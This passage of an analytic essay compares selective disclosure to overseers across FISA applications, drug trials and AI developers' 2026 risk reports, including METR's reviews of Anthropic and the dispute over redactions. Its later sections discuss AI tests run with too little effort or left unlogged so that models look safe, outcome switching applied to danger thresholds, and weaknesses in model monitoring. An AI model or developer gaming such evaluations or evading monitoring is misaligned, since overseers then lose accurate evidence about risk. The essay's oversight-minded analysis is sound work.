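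The auditors checked whether the file supported what the FBI had written and did not set out to look for missing facts, so the small number of material errors is less reassuring than it seems. Even so, two of the four material errors were omissions. In one, the FBI told the court that a target had expressed support for an organisation but left out its own evidence that the target had said this to provoke a reaction from law enforcement. In the other, it left out the required statement on an informant's reliability. Four errors are too few to generalise from, but they suggest that a search for omissions would have found more.

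It also matters who decides what is material, and here it was the DOJ, which had filed the applications. The DOJ was at least stricter than some FBI offices. One office had dismissed a point as "subjective" and "not material to probable cause", and the DOJ later classed it as one of the four. In earlier internal reviews, the FBI and the DOJ had identified about 390 problems and judged none of them material.

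By contrast, the DOJ eventually accepted that at least two of the four Page applications lacked probable cause. Those applications had been examined far more closely than the 29, including for what the FBI had left out.

### The government's replies

The FBI agreed with the inspector general's recommendations and pointed out that all 29 applications predated the more than 40 reforms its director ordered in December 2019. But one field office complained that the procedure was diverting effort to "the creation of picture perfect Woods binders" in which documents support even facts that have no bearing on probable cause.

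The complaint has some merit. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General acknowledged that compiling a file is slow manual work, which agents do alongside urgent investigations. Time spent confirming dates leaves less time to look for evidence in the target's favour. But the inspector general had good reason to insist on small details too, because the habits that let through a wrong date can also let through more serious errors. Agents also can't easily tell in advance which facts will matter.

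It is harder to believe that the government described the audit in good faith. In July 2020 the FBI told the press that there were about 201 non-material errors, and that these "include minor typographical errors, such as misspelled words, and slight date inaccuracies". The statement was true, but 124 of the 201 errors were of other kinds.

A statement to the court itself had a similar fault. In 2020 the FBI ordered its offices to locate the supporting file for every application since January 2015, and that November the DOJ told the court that the FBI had accounted for all of the files. But the files for at least 183 of the more than 7,000 applications had been missing or incomplete. An FBI official explained that a file counted as "accounted for" if an office put together a new one before the deadline. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General said the wording was too imprecise for the court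 to assess how badly the FBI had broken its own rules. It did not accuse anyone of intending to mislead, but the DOJ made the statement while the court was examining whether it could trust what the FBI told it.

### Remedies

On 17 December 2019, eight days after the inspector general published the Page report, the court ordered the government to explain under oath how it would fix its applications. The court wanted each statement of facts to reflect "accurately and completely" the material information that the FBI possessed, according to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *Order Appointing an Amicus Curiae* (2020). The government sent its plan on 10 January, in the Department of Justice's *Response to the Court's Order Dated December 17, 2019* (2020). The court appointed an outside lawyer to assess the plan. He found it insufficient, and the government then agreed to go further.

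One of the changes was that, since July 2021, the agent who runs the investigation has normally sworn to the facts. Previously a manager at FBI headquarters did this, usually without detailed knowledge of the case. With the change, colleagues who withhold awkward facts are less likely to leave someone swearing in good faith to a misleading account.

In March 2020 the court also began requiring the FBI to certify in each application that it had told the DOJ's lawyers everything that might reasonably cast doubt on the application's accuracy or on probable cause. An agent can no longer say that nobody asked for unfavourable facts, and a knowingly false certificate could lead to prosecution. The requirement helps less when an agent honestly fails to see that a fact is unfavourable, as several in the Page case claimed to have done.

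Completeness reviews address that weakness more directly. In May 2020, DOJ lawyers began checking a sample of applications for material information that the FBI had left out. They told the DOJ Office of the Inspector General that the reviews were time-consuming but had already proved useful. The DOJ also planned to stop telling field offices in advance which applications it would check for accuracy. Sampling may deter omissions even in applications that nobody reviews, provided agents cannot predict which ones will be reviewed. The reviewers still work for the department that files the applications.

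Congress wrote some of these changes into the Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act of April 2024. The Act requires sworn statements of fact and a certificate much like the one the court had ordered. It also restricts the use of research paid for by political organisations and, where possible, sends renewals to the judge who approved the original application. A judge who had seen all four Page applications might have asked why an interview meant to corroborate Steele had produced nothing specific. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *In re Accuracy Concerns Regarding FBI Matters Submitted to the FISC* lists the court's own case on accuracy as ongoing.

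Since 2015 the court has also been able to call on a panel of outside lawyers, mainly for new or significant questions of law. Critics of the court have long wanted such advocates to take part more often. An advocate could have asked what Steele's source had told the FBI, but would have needed access to the case file to find out what the FBI had left out. The application alone would have given the advocate no more evidence than the judge had.

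## Drug trials reported one way to the regulator and another to doctors

To sell a medicine in the United States, a drug company must send its trial results to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The company or its researchers may also publish the trials in medical journals, where doctors read about them. Anyone with both versions can count the differences, so researchers have measured selective disclosure more precisely here than in any of the earlier cases.

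The FDA hears about a trial before anyone knows how it will turn out. A company must register every trial it intends to use to support an application, with a protocol that fixes how it will collect and analyse the data. Afterwards it must report the results those methods gave and hand over the raw data, which the agency's statisticians check. For a long time, journals had no such rule, so authors could decide what to write up after they had seen the results.

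### Seventy-four antidepressant trials

*Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner, Matthews and colleagues, 2008) compared the trial results reported to the FDA with those published in journals for 12 antidepressants that the agency approved between 1987 and 2004. Erick Turner, a former FDA drug reviewer, and his team collected the agency's internal reviews, some of which colleagues had obtained under freedom-of-information law. The reviews covered 74 placebo-controlled trials with 12,564 patients. The team then looked for a journal article on each trial and wrote to the manufacturer if it found none.

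| FDA's judgement | Trials | Article agreed with the FDA | Article presented the trial as positive, against the FDA's view | No article found |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Positive | 38 | 37 | – | 1 |
| Questionable | 12 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Negative | 24 | 3 | 5 | 16 |

A doctor who read all the published articles would have found 51, of which 48 (94%) were favourable, but the FDA had judged only 38 of the 74 trials (51%) positive. The unpublished trials were about as large as the published ones, so size doesn't explain the difference.

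Of the 23 trials with no article, 22 had failed to satisfy the FDA. A doctor who knew that a trial existed and had never been published could therefore have been about 96% sure that it was not a success, as the unravelling argument predicts. But this inference protects only readers who know that a trial is missing, and doctors generally had no list of the trials.

Turner and his colleagues also measured how much better the drugs looked in journals than in the FDA's data. They compared effect sizes. An effect size is the difference between the average results on the drug and on placebo, divided by the standard deviation of patients' scores. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. The average was 0.41 in the journal articles and 0.31 in the FDA's data, so the published figure was 32% higher. For individual drugs, it was between 11% and 69% higher.

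When they used the FDA's data for the published trials alone, the average was 0.37. Leaving out the unpublished trials therefore accounts for about 0.06 of the 0.10 difference, and about 0.04 comes from how the articles reported the published trials.

All 12 drugs still beat placebo when the team combined each one's trials, but the journal articles had overstated how well they worked. That can matter to a doctor weighing a modest benefit against side effects. The study does not establish who was responsible. Companies may not have submitted the unfavourable trials, or journals may have rejected them. The team excluded articles that covered several trials at once, so it probably counted some trials as unpublished even though they had appeared in such articles.

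### Outcome switching

Journals' preference for positive results less easily explains the 11 articles that contradicted the FDA. In each of these trials, the drug had shown no significant benefit on the main measure in the protocol, but the article presented a measure on which the drug did well as if it had been the main one. Two articles reported the result on the original measure less prominently, and nine left it out.

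This practice is called outcome switching, and it can mislead even if every number in the article is correct. At the usual threshold for statistical significance, a useless drug has about a 2.5% chance of appearing better than placebo on any one measure. If a trial records *n* unrelated measures, the chance that at least one of them favours the drug is

1 − 0.975^*n*

which is 22% for ten measures and 40% for twenty. Different measures of the same patients' depression tend to move together, so the real chance is lower. But a reader who sees only the winning measure can't tell how many others the researchers tried.

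Turner and colleagues said that the planned measure is not necessarily the best one. Its advantage is that the trial researchers chose it before they knew which measure would make the drug look good. Few of the articles named a main outcome, so Turner's team had to use some judgement, and treated the result that came first as the main one.

### Registering trials before the results exist

Public registration gives doctors and other researchers part of the FDA's advantage. The American registry, ClinicalTrials.gov, opened in 2000. Researchers list a trial there and state the main outcome it measures. In 2004 an international committee of journal editors announced that it would require advance registration for publication, and registrations rose by 73% over five months in 2005. A 2007 law made registration compulsory for many trials and required sponsors to post results. Under current rules,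 sponsors must register within 21 days of enrolling the first patient and post summary results within a year of the trial's main completion date, according to *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities*.

In Dye's model, a sender with bad news can pretend to have no evidence. A company that has registered a trial can't easily do this, because anyone can see that the trial took place and that its results are missing.

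Reporting has improved since then. *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner, Cipriani and colleagues, 2022) repeated the comparison for four antidepressants approved between 2008 and 2013. The FDA judged 15 of the drugs' 30 trials positive, and journal articles reported all 15 faithfully. They also faithfully reported seven of the other 15 (47%), compared with 4 of 37 (11%) for the older drugs. (The original paper counted 3 of 36.) Inflation of the effect size halved from 0.10 to 0.05, and disappeared when the researchers counted only doses that the FDA had unambiguously approved.

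Six of the eight remaining trials were never published. The other two appeared only in one article, which pooled them and changed the method of handling patients who had dropped out. The pooled result was statistically significant, but it was not when Turner's team pooled the results from the originally planned method. The article did include the disappointing results of the separate trials, but they started on the fifth page of its results section, a small-scale example of burying in volume.

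The follow-up covered only four drugs, and it can't show that registration caused the improvement. Turner and his co-authors thought the new rules had played a major part, but acknowledged that lawsuits and bad publicity over antidepressants might have been enough on their own.

*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all funded by a US government institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the main outcome. Of the 25 published from 2000 onwards, only two (8%) did. Researchers had registered all of the later trials before publication, but none of the earlier ones.

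Outcome switching could explain much of the fall. Twelve of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on some other measure related to heart disease. If the researchers could have presented that measure as the main one, almost half of the trials might have looked successful, which is not far below the earlier rate.

But the later trials are exactly the registered ones, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of registration from that of anything else that changed around 2000. Kaplan and Irvin said they could not infer a cause. They found some rival explanations unlikely. For example, researchers had compared the treatment with a placebo about as often in both periods, so the later drugs were not tested against stronger alternatives. Other explanations remain possible. Ordinary heart care had improved, which leaves less room for a new treatment to help. The institute also took a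 direct part in nearly 80% of the later trials, while outside researchers had initiated most of the earlier ones.

Eighteen of the 25 later trials began in the 1990s, before the registry opened, so they were registered when they were already under way, though before their results were published. Registration may have discouraged researchers from switching outcomes late, but it can't have influenced how those trials were designed.

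Low success rates are not unusual among very large trials. *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials* covers 120 of them, of which 33 (28%) significantly favoured the treatment on the main outcome. Registration probably reduced the number of positive findings in heart disease, but the fall from 57% to 8% likely overstates its effect. The antidepressant studies are better evidence that selective reporting inflates results, because they compare what the regulator was told about each trial with what doctors were told.

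Registration also achieves little if nobody compares the entry with the article. Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019), in *COMPare*, made this comparison for 67 trials from late 2015 and early 2016, published in five leading journals that had endorsed a standard for reporting trials. They considered 58 of the trials misreported and tried to publish a correction for each. According to *Influence of peer review on the reporting of primary outcome(s)*, the articles omitted 354 planned outcomes and added 357 new ones without disclosing the additions. The totals include minor outcomes as well as main ones, so they do not show how often these changes altered a trial's conclusion. The journals could have made the same comparison before publication.

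### Missing results and rare fines

Most of the more than 500,000 studies on ClinicalTrials.gov in July 2024 were exempt from the American legal duty to post results, according to *The importance of ClinicalTrials.gov in informing trial design, conduct, and results*. The exempt studies included observational studies and the earliest trials of new drugs.

Many sponsors fail to meet the duty even where it very probably applies. The FDA (2026) found no results for 29.6% of such trials. On 30 March 2026 it sent reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers about over 3,000 trials. Marty Makary, then its commissioner, accused companies of "suppressing unfavorable clinical trial results". Some surely do, but neglect may explain some of the missing results. The FDA's figure does not separate favorable results from unfavorable ones, and the agency also sent reminders about publicly funded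 trials.

The law allows fines of up to $10,000 a day. The Center Square reported that by April 2026 the FDA had sent 232 preliminary notices since 2013 and eight formal notices since 2021, but had not fined anyone. Turner and colleagues estimated that it could have collected over $5 billion in fines by 2022. In October 2026 the FDA sent formal notices to two more companies, Duchesnay and Addex (Russo, 2026, *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data*).

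The warnings may still work despite the lack of fines. The FDA considers later corrections before it imposes a penalty, and its *ClinicalTrials.gov* enforcement page gives the date of a response letter for six of the first eight notices. But the FDA issued only eight formal notices in five years, while thousands of trials had missing results, so a sponsor could reasonably expect not to receive one.

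Europe's newer law has not done better so far. Since 2022, sponsors there have had to post results on an EU registry within 12 months of a trial's end. Bruckner's team checked the first 234 trials to fall due, in *Half of clinical trials of medicines in Europe violate new transparency law*. Sponsors had reported 116 on time and 20 late, and had published no substantive results for the other 98. The team also found 47 supposed results documents that omitted data for at least one main outcome, the number of participants, or both. A regulator that counted uploaded files would have counted these as compliant. Citeline's *Under Half Of CTIS Trials Met Results Reporting Requirements* (2026) reports that some sponsors had redacted the data.

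In EMA's *Joint response from European Medicines Regulatory Network to letter* (2026), European regulators had already promised to send email reminders, improve monitoring and publish counts of trials with results. The response does not mention fines, but says member states are considering further measures. These figures are early, since most of the more than 8,400 trials in the registry are still running or ended recently.

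In Britain, registering a trial and publishing a summary of its results became legal duties only on 28 April 2026. The HRA's *Research transparency requirements for clinical trials* explains that a sponsor must register a trial before recruiting the first participant or within 90 days of approval, whichever is sooner. *Latest research transparency data shows record number of studies registered* reports that, before the change, the people running two thirds of the studies that closed in 2023 either had not posted results on a registry or had not told the regulator that they had.

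Compliance is much better for studies that the FDA asks for, or a company promises, when the agency approves a drug. Companies completed these for nearly nine out of ten drugs and published the vast majority of the results, according to RAPS's *Study* (2026). This may be because the FDA knows which studies it is waiting for. With ordinary trials, it relies partly on sponsors to say when they have finished. *Misreporting of Patient-Relevant and Study Design Elements in Anesthesiology Randomized Controlled Trials* cites research that found some sponsors had left completed trials marked "ongoing" to avoid disclosure.

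### What AI testing could borrow

An AGI project could give its overseers a similar list before testing a new model. Each entry would state the capability being tested, the version of the model, the tools it may use and the score that counts as dangerous. The project would then log every result, including those from abandoned tests, and an overseer with the list would notice if one were missing.

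Fixing the threshold and the scoring method in advance would prevent the equivalent of outcome switching. Suppose a project tests a model's ability to plan a cyberattack with three sets of tools, and the model solves 20%, 35% and 60% of the tasks. If the danger threshold is 50%, the best score is above it but the average, 38%, is below. The project could truthfully report either. If it had committed beforehand to reporting the best score, it would have to report that the model had crossed the threshold.

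A drug company hopes its trial will find an effect, while an AI developer testing for dangerous abilities usually hopes to find none. A sloppy trial tends to hurt the drug company because it can miss a real benefit, but sloppy testing helps the developer because a model can look harmless if the testers barely try to draw out what it can do. An AI test plan would therefore also have to set a minimum amount of effort.

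AI tests are also much quicker to run and easier to hide than drug trials. A trial takes months or years and leaves records at every hospital involved, so a company would struggle to run one secretly and register it after seeing the result. An AI team can run a test in an afternoon and enter it in the official log only if the score is reassuring. The log would be more trustworthy if the computers that run the tests created it automatically.

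Testers also often notice odd behaviour and invent a test on the spot, which may reveal a danger that nobody had planned to look for. It would be foolish to forbid such tests or ignore their results, but the project could log them and mark them as unplanned. The log might run to many thousands of entries, enough to hide a bad result among them, so an overseer would need to sample the underlying test records as well as read the project's summary.

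## Anthropic's 2026 risk report and the evidence outsiders could not see

Turner and his colleagues had the FDA's version of the antidepressant trials, so they could show that journals had made the drugs look better than they were. Outsiders can rarely compare an AI developer's public and private accounts this way, but in 2026 a partial comparison was possible. In August, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a report on the risks of its own AI. It gave a fuller private version to Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), a nonprofit that tests frontier models. On one important question, the private version was less reassuring than the public one.

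The question was how much AI is speeding up the development of better AI. If each model helps to build the next, capabilities could advance faster than anyone outside the company can assess them. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of safety rules that the company wrote for itself, has an early-warning threshold for this. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, summarises the version in force since July. Anthropic meets the threshold when two conditions hold:

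- it observes or expects overall progress in capabilities to be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research
- the speed-up is plausibly due to AI automating the research, and not to faster growth in computing power or other inputs

Doubling the overall pace takes much more than doubling the work of each researcher. A model's capability depends on the computing power used to train it multiplied by the efficiency of the training methods, so their growth rates add. Suppose each has been contributing one unit of progress a year, for a total of two. If computing power keeps adding one unit, methods must add three, triple their old rate, for the total to reach four. Better methods require both researchers' work and experiments, and experiments use computing power that AI cannot easily supply. Cotra assumes that these two inputs matter equally, so tripling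 the output with the same computing power takes 3² = 9 times the work. Under different assumptions she gets a range of roughly four to nine times, and she thinks the current figure may be closer to ten because researchers use up the easy ideas faster. A company could therefore multiply its researchers' work several times over and still be below the threshold.

### A missing answer in the February report

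In its first risk report, in February 2026, Anthropic argued that the catastrophic risk from its models automating research was very low. Part of the evidence was a survey about how people used Claude Opus 4.6. METR reviewed the report and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as negative. That made the summary slightly false as well as incomplete, but nothing in the review suggests this was deliberate.

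The survey would have been weak evidence even with the right count. METR thought the survey had too few respondents and its questions were too coarse, and METR had found in earlier research that people answer such surveys unreliably. METR would probably have rejected the conclusion if it had seen only the evidence in the report. It accepted the conclusion because its own tests of the model supported it, and because nobody had publicly reported that the model was automating research in any important field.

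METR published two reviews, one of the report as first received and another that anticipated Anthropic's corrections. It recommended the first to readers and listed the differences. This was helpful because a reader who sees only a corrected report can't tell that an outsider had to ask for the corrections.

METR also objected that Anthropic had asked whether AI could automate research completely, but had overlooked the possibility that AI would greatly speed up research long before then. This objection turned out to matter more than the survey. The threshold that took effect in July covers this case.

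### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

Anthropic published its second report on 14 August. The 186-page report covered February to July, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic rated the risk from automated research as low, but less confidently than before, because its best tests had become too easy for the models and no longer measured much.

In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, in which the company's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private report that one of the company's leading indicators implied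 a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

The public wording was defensible, since the company's best guess was below two, but it left out the uncertainty. If the estimate is 1.97 with a standard error of 0.2 (an invented figure) and the errors are normally distributed, there is a 44% chance that the true factor is above two. Anthropic believed its estimate erred on the high side, which would lower this chance somewhat, but a reader who sees "not yet" will assume the chance is close to zero.

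The wording also addressed only half of the threshold's first condition, which Anthropic can meet through either what it has observed or what it expects. A company at 1.97 with better models on the way could still expect to pass two soon.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. The two judgements are consistent, because an early warning is supposed to come before the danger is high. For 12 weeks, the public sentence left readers too confident that the models had not crossed the threshold, although it did not hide a high risk of catastrophe.

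The more cautious estimate was in a version of Anthropic's report that the public did not have, so even a patient reader of the public version could not have found it. The problem does not seem to have been information buried in volume, as it was with Boeing, whose regulators had descriptions of MCAS scattered across many documents. The length of Anthropic's report is easy to justify, since the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who reads such documents regularly, found almost all of it meaningfully new.

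### The same claim in later documents

Anthropic described the speed-up several more times that autumn, sometimes in system cards, the documents in which a developer reports its tests of a new model. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, recalls that Anthropic estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times in the card for Claude Opus 5.5 in late September. Cotra reports that in early November Anthropic wrote in its S-1, the filing a company makes before it sells shares to the American public, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended S-1 on 10 November, Anthropic said that it had met the threshold.

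| Date in 2026 | Document | How Anthropic described the speed-up |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 14 August | Risk report, public version | "not yet by a factor of 2" |
| August | Risk report, private version | just below 2, but above 2 is "plausible" |
| Late September | System card for Claude Opus 5.5 | at least 1.5 |
| Early November | S-1 | "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| 10 November | Amended S-1 | threshold met |

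"At least 1.5" is true whether the factor is 1.6 or 3. It resembles the ranges that senders could report in the experiment by Deversi and his colleagues, where vagueness hurt naive readers. But a low floor can also reflect honest caution. METR spent weeks with the internal data and would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3.

The amended filing was more careful than the table suggests. In it, Anthropic said it based the finding on its overall rate of progress and on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. It could therefore declare the threshold met without contradicting what it had told the public in August. The finding changed from "not yet" to "met" in less than three months. Some of that change surely reflects real progress, since the August report only covered the period up to 15 July, but progress can't account for all of it, because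 the private version already called a factor above two plausible.

Another system card, for Claude Mythos 5.1, included a summary of METR's preliminary assessment of how well the model could do AI research (METR, 2026). A reader in September might have taken some comfort from METR's involvement, but the assessment rested mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. METR also had ten business days to run a small number of tests itself. It drafted the summary, Anthropic had the opportunity to edit it, and METR approved the final text. METR disclosed most of this in a note at the top of its own copy, but an outside evaluator's name in a company document can still suggest more independence than such a check has.

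### Eleven weeks with the internal data

By then METR was already conducting a much more thorough investigation. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October to find out how much AI was accelerating the company's research. They held about 15 interviews and took no payment, though Anthropic gave them free use of its models, mostly for analysing data.

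METR saw the kind of figures that Anthropic's own staff use, whereas the supervisors inside Lehman Brothers never saw the daily report with the Repo 105 column. The figures included measurements from each stage of training, the scores of unreleased models, the company's analyses of its own speed-up and its forecasts for a future model. Mowshowitz quotes METR calling the access "unprecedented". Anthropic could still decline individual requests, and METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself or have the chance to.

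The result was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but the team said that neither 1.3 times nor 3 times would be surprising.

The evidence readers can inspect comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. In METR's main analysis, scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Brinsa points out that this interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR varied its assumption about how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

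When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny relays two possible explanations from METR. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. An unusually slow period at Anthropic before late 2025 would also make the later pace look faster than it was. Such a period would affect the threshold comparison too, because the policy's baseline is the fastest sustained rate of progress before AI helped much, whereas METR used the average of one 19-month period. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the study or see the redacted evidence, still reads the findings as showing that Anthropic had crossed the threshold.

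Adding Anthropic's newest unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7, the figure in an earlier system card, to 1.9, and made a lasting change of pace more plausible. Mowshowitz thinks someone who looked only at the public models could reasonably see a single jump with no lasting change. Leaving out unreleased models is a little like leaving out unpublished antidepressant trials, because a trend can have the wrong slope even if every point on it is accurate.

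METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It thought causes other than AI had played a large part in late 2025, and one researcher named hiring as probably the biggest. By October 2026, its rough guess was that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. In informal polls on the company's Slack, staff said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster on average. METR treated this as very loose evidence, though the figure is close to what Cotra's arithmetic would predict.

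### The redactions

Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public from METR's report. METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed what METR called "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". The stated purpose was to keep confidential details from speeding up rival developers.

METR had the right to state that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its own findings depended on them. It used this right to publish a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. The missing evidence includes estimates of how fast Anthropic's methods are improving, forecasts, and details of the bottlenecks that might slow progress. METR's reasons for attributing most of the speed-up to AI are also largely missing. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing the redacted information.

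The company's explanation is plausible. Knowing which methods speed up training, and by how much, would help any competitor, and faster competitors would worsen the underlying safety problem. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its scaling policy, wrote on X that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, according to an Associated Press report that Brinsa cites. METR reported the company's reason without endorsing it, and wrote that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

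How far readers can rely on that judgement depends partly on METR's independence. According to Bot Mutiny, METR acknowledged that it might lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions. One team member had also discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. METR disclosed both facts. They don't show that its conclusions were biased, and a timid evaluator would have been unlikely to conclude that progress had doubled. But outsiders can't repeat the analysis to check for bias.

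The redacted evidence was mixed. METR wrote that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine it. What Anthropic removed may therefore not be alarming, even though the unravelling argument would suggest that it is. Anthropic would want to hide a good training method from rivals regardless of what the method implied about risk.

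Midway through the project, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between improving capabilities and safety work. METR had not reached any conclusion on this, so there was no finding to redact. This gap would come under information generation in Ezell and Bucknall's classification, because it affected whether the evidence would exist in usable form. Anthropic may have had an ordinary reason, such as lack of time, and it did let METR mention the check, which is how readers know about it.

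### Another difference between the versions

METR had meanwhile reviewed a different part of the August report, on whether Anthropic's models might cause catastrophic harm by pursuing aims their developers did not intend. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the company's internal version and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review and did neither. METR made minor changes after the company commented but did not alter its conclusions.

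The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low. Their main reason was that the models were not yet capable of catastrophic harm, and they gave less weight to the company's safeguards. But they thought the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also made them think that its monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

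It is reasonable to withhold examples of how monitoring fails, because they could help somebody evade it. But as with the factor of two, the public version was the more reassuring one. Two differences are too few to prove a pattern, and reviewers are more likely to mention differences that worry them. Still, an overseer that received only the public report would have reason to ask whether other passages had also become more reassuring.

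### Framing and declared secrecy

No source shows that Anthropic intended to mislead anyone, and some of what it did is hard to reconcile with such an intention. It gave METR the private report, which made its public wording look poor, and then let METR publish the comparison even though Anthropic had the right to redact it. By contrast, Facebook's Oversight Board learned the scale of cross-check only because an employee took documents, and Valukas learned about Repo 105 only after Lehman was bankrupt.

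Anthropic also volunteered facts that reflected badly on it. In the August report, it disclosed that its filters against bioweapons content had been off for 133 million exchanges with contractors (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*). The gap had lasted 11 months, and because of it the company withdrew part of its more favourable February verdict. The company also revealed that it had a somewhat more capable model than its best released one, called only Model 2, which it planned to use only internally.

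Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, was pleasantly surprised that the company disclosed so many mistakes, but his praise held only "if we presume they are not silently omitting the worst of it". Volunteering bad news suggests good faith but can't show that a report is complete. He also noted that the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of Anthropic's board, could have requested an external review of the report but had not.

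The August sentence is the closest match to selective disclosure. It was true as a best guess, and it stopped just short of a threshold that the company had set for itself. The qualification that would have changed a reader's impression was in the version that most readers could not see, which makes this framing, whatever the motive. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) has a section on the scope of its redactions, so readers knew that the public version was incomplete. That warning would not have helped them much here, because "not yet by a factor of 2" reads as a finished statement, with no sign that a more doubtful one exists.

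The redactions in METR's own report are much closer to declared secrecy. Readers know that most of the best evidence is missing, roughly what it concerned, who removed it and why. Meta's refusal to give the Oversight Board its list of cross-check users left a similarly visible gap. Anthropic's secrecy was less worrying in one way. The company let METR publish a conclusion more alarming than its own statement in August, which suggests the redactions were not meant to hide how fast it was moving.

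That makes the redactions more honest than the August sentence, but they can still do harm. The public can see that evidence is missing but can't tell whether METR interpreted it correctly. Researchers at rival companies are best placed to find a mistake, but Anthropic most wants to keep the missing evidence from them.

### The request from the House of Commons

On 27 November Liam Byrne, who chairs the British House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, wrote to Anthropic to request an unredacted copy of METR's report and ask about the basis for the redactions.

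White (2026), who heads Anthropic's business in the UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December. She wrote that the company could not provide the unredacted report or the missing material because the omitted information was "highly commercially sensitive" and could speed up other developers. She said Anthropic broadly agreed with METR's conclusions, which she called serious. She also accepted that the redactions make it "hard for others to verify METR's work", and described this as a trade-off the company was still assessing.

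Her refusal was candid, and more useful to the committee than a vague promise to cooperate would have been. But the reason she gave was an argument against publishing the evidence, where competitors could read it. It did little to justify withholding the evidence from a committee that would read it in private.

Byrne (2026) made this point in his reply the same day. He recognised the case for not publishing commercially sensitive material, but wrote that this "does not preclude its confidential disclosure to a parliamentary committee". He added that the company's reasoning reinforced concerns that frontier developers put competition ahead of public safety. This criticism is a little harsh, since a method that speeds up rivals is a safety concern as well as a commercial one. He asked for a confidential copy by 11 December, a deadline that had not passed as of 5 December.

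Anthropic could reasonably worry that a copy would leak, or that granting one committee's request would lead legislatures around the world to make their own. When North Korea made a similar argument about its military sites, the IAEA offered to discuss how to protect the secrets. Anthropic already had such an arrangement with METR, which read the material and let Anthropic redact what METR published. A parliamentary committee might well refuse to give a company that much control over its findings.

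White's letter also mentioned how much Anthropic values its work with the UK's AI Security Institute, which tests models for the government. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that in September the company had declined to submit its latest model to a leading British safety institute, but White did not mention this. The omission probably misled nobody, because the refusal had been in the news and the committee was well placed to know about it. A partner state that relied on such letters for its information would have had a more flattering picture of the relationship.

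## Legal duties to tell the whole truth, and what AI law requires

Anthropic's "not yet by a factor of 2" was true as a best guess, so a law that only forbade lying would not have prohibited it. Many laws require more. From weakest to strongest, the legal duties are to say nothing false, to avoid half-truths, to report certain facts, and to give a fair picture of everything that matters.

### Literal truth

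American perjury law imposes the weakest duty. In June 1966 the film producer Samuel Bronston testified under oath at a bankruptcy hearing about his company's assets. A creditor's lawyer asked whether he had any Swiss bank accounts, and he said no. The lawyer then asked whether he ever had. Bronston replied that the company had once had an account in Zurich for about six months. This was true, but Bronston had also kept a personal account in Geneva for nearly five years and had written more than $180,000 of cheques on it.

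A jury convicted Bronston of perjury, but the Supreme Court unanimously reversed in *Bronston v. United States* (1973). Chief Justice Warren Burger accepted that Bronston might have planned his answers to evade the question. But the statute punishes a witness for stating what he does not believe, and Bronston had not done that. The lawyer was responsible for noticing that the reply did not fit the question and asking again. Burger also thought witnesses would be afraid to testify if juries could convict them for what an answer implied.

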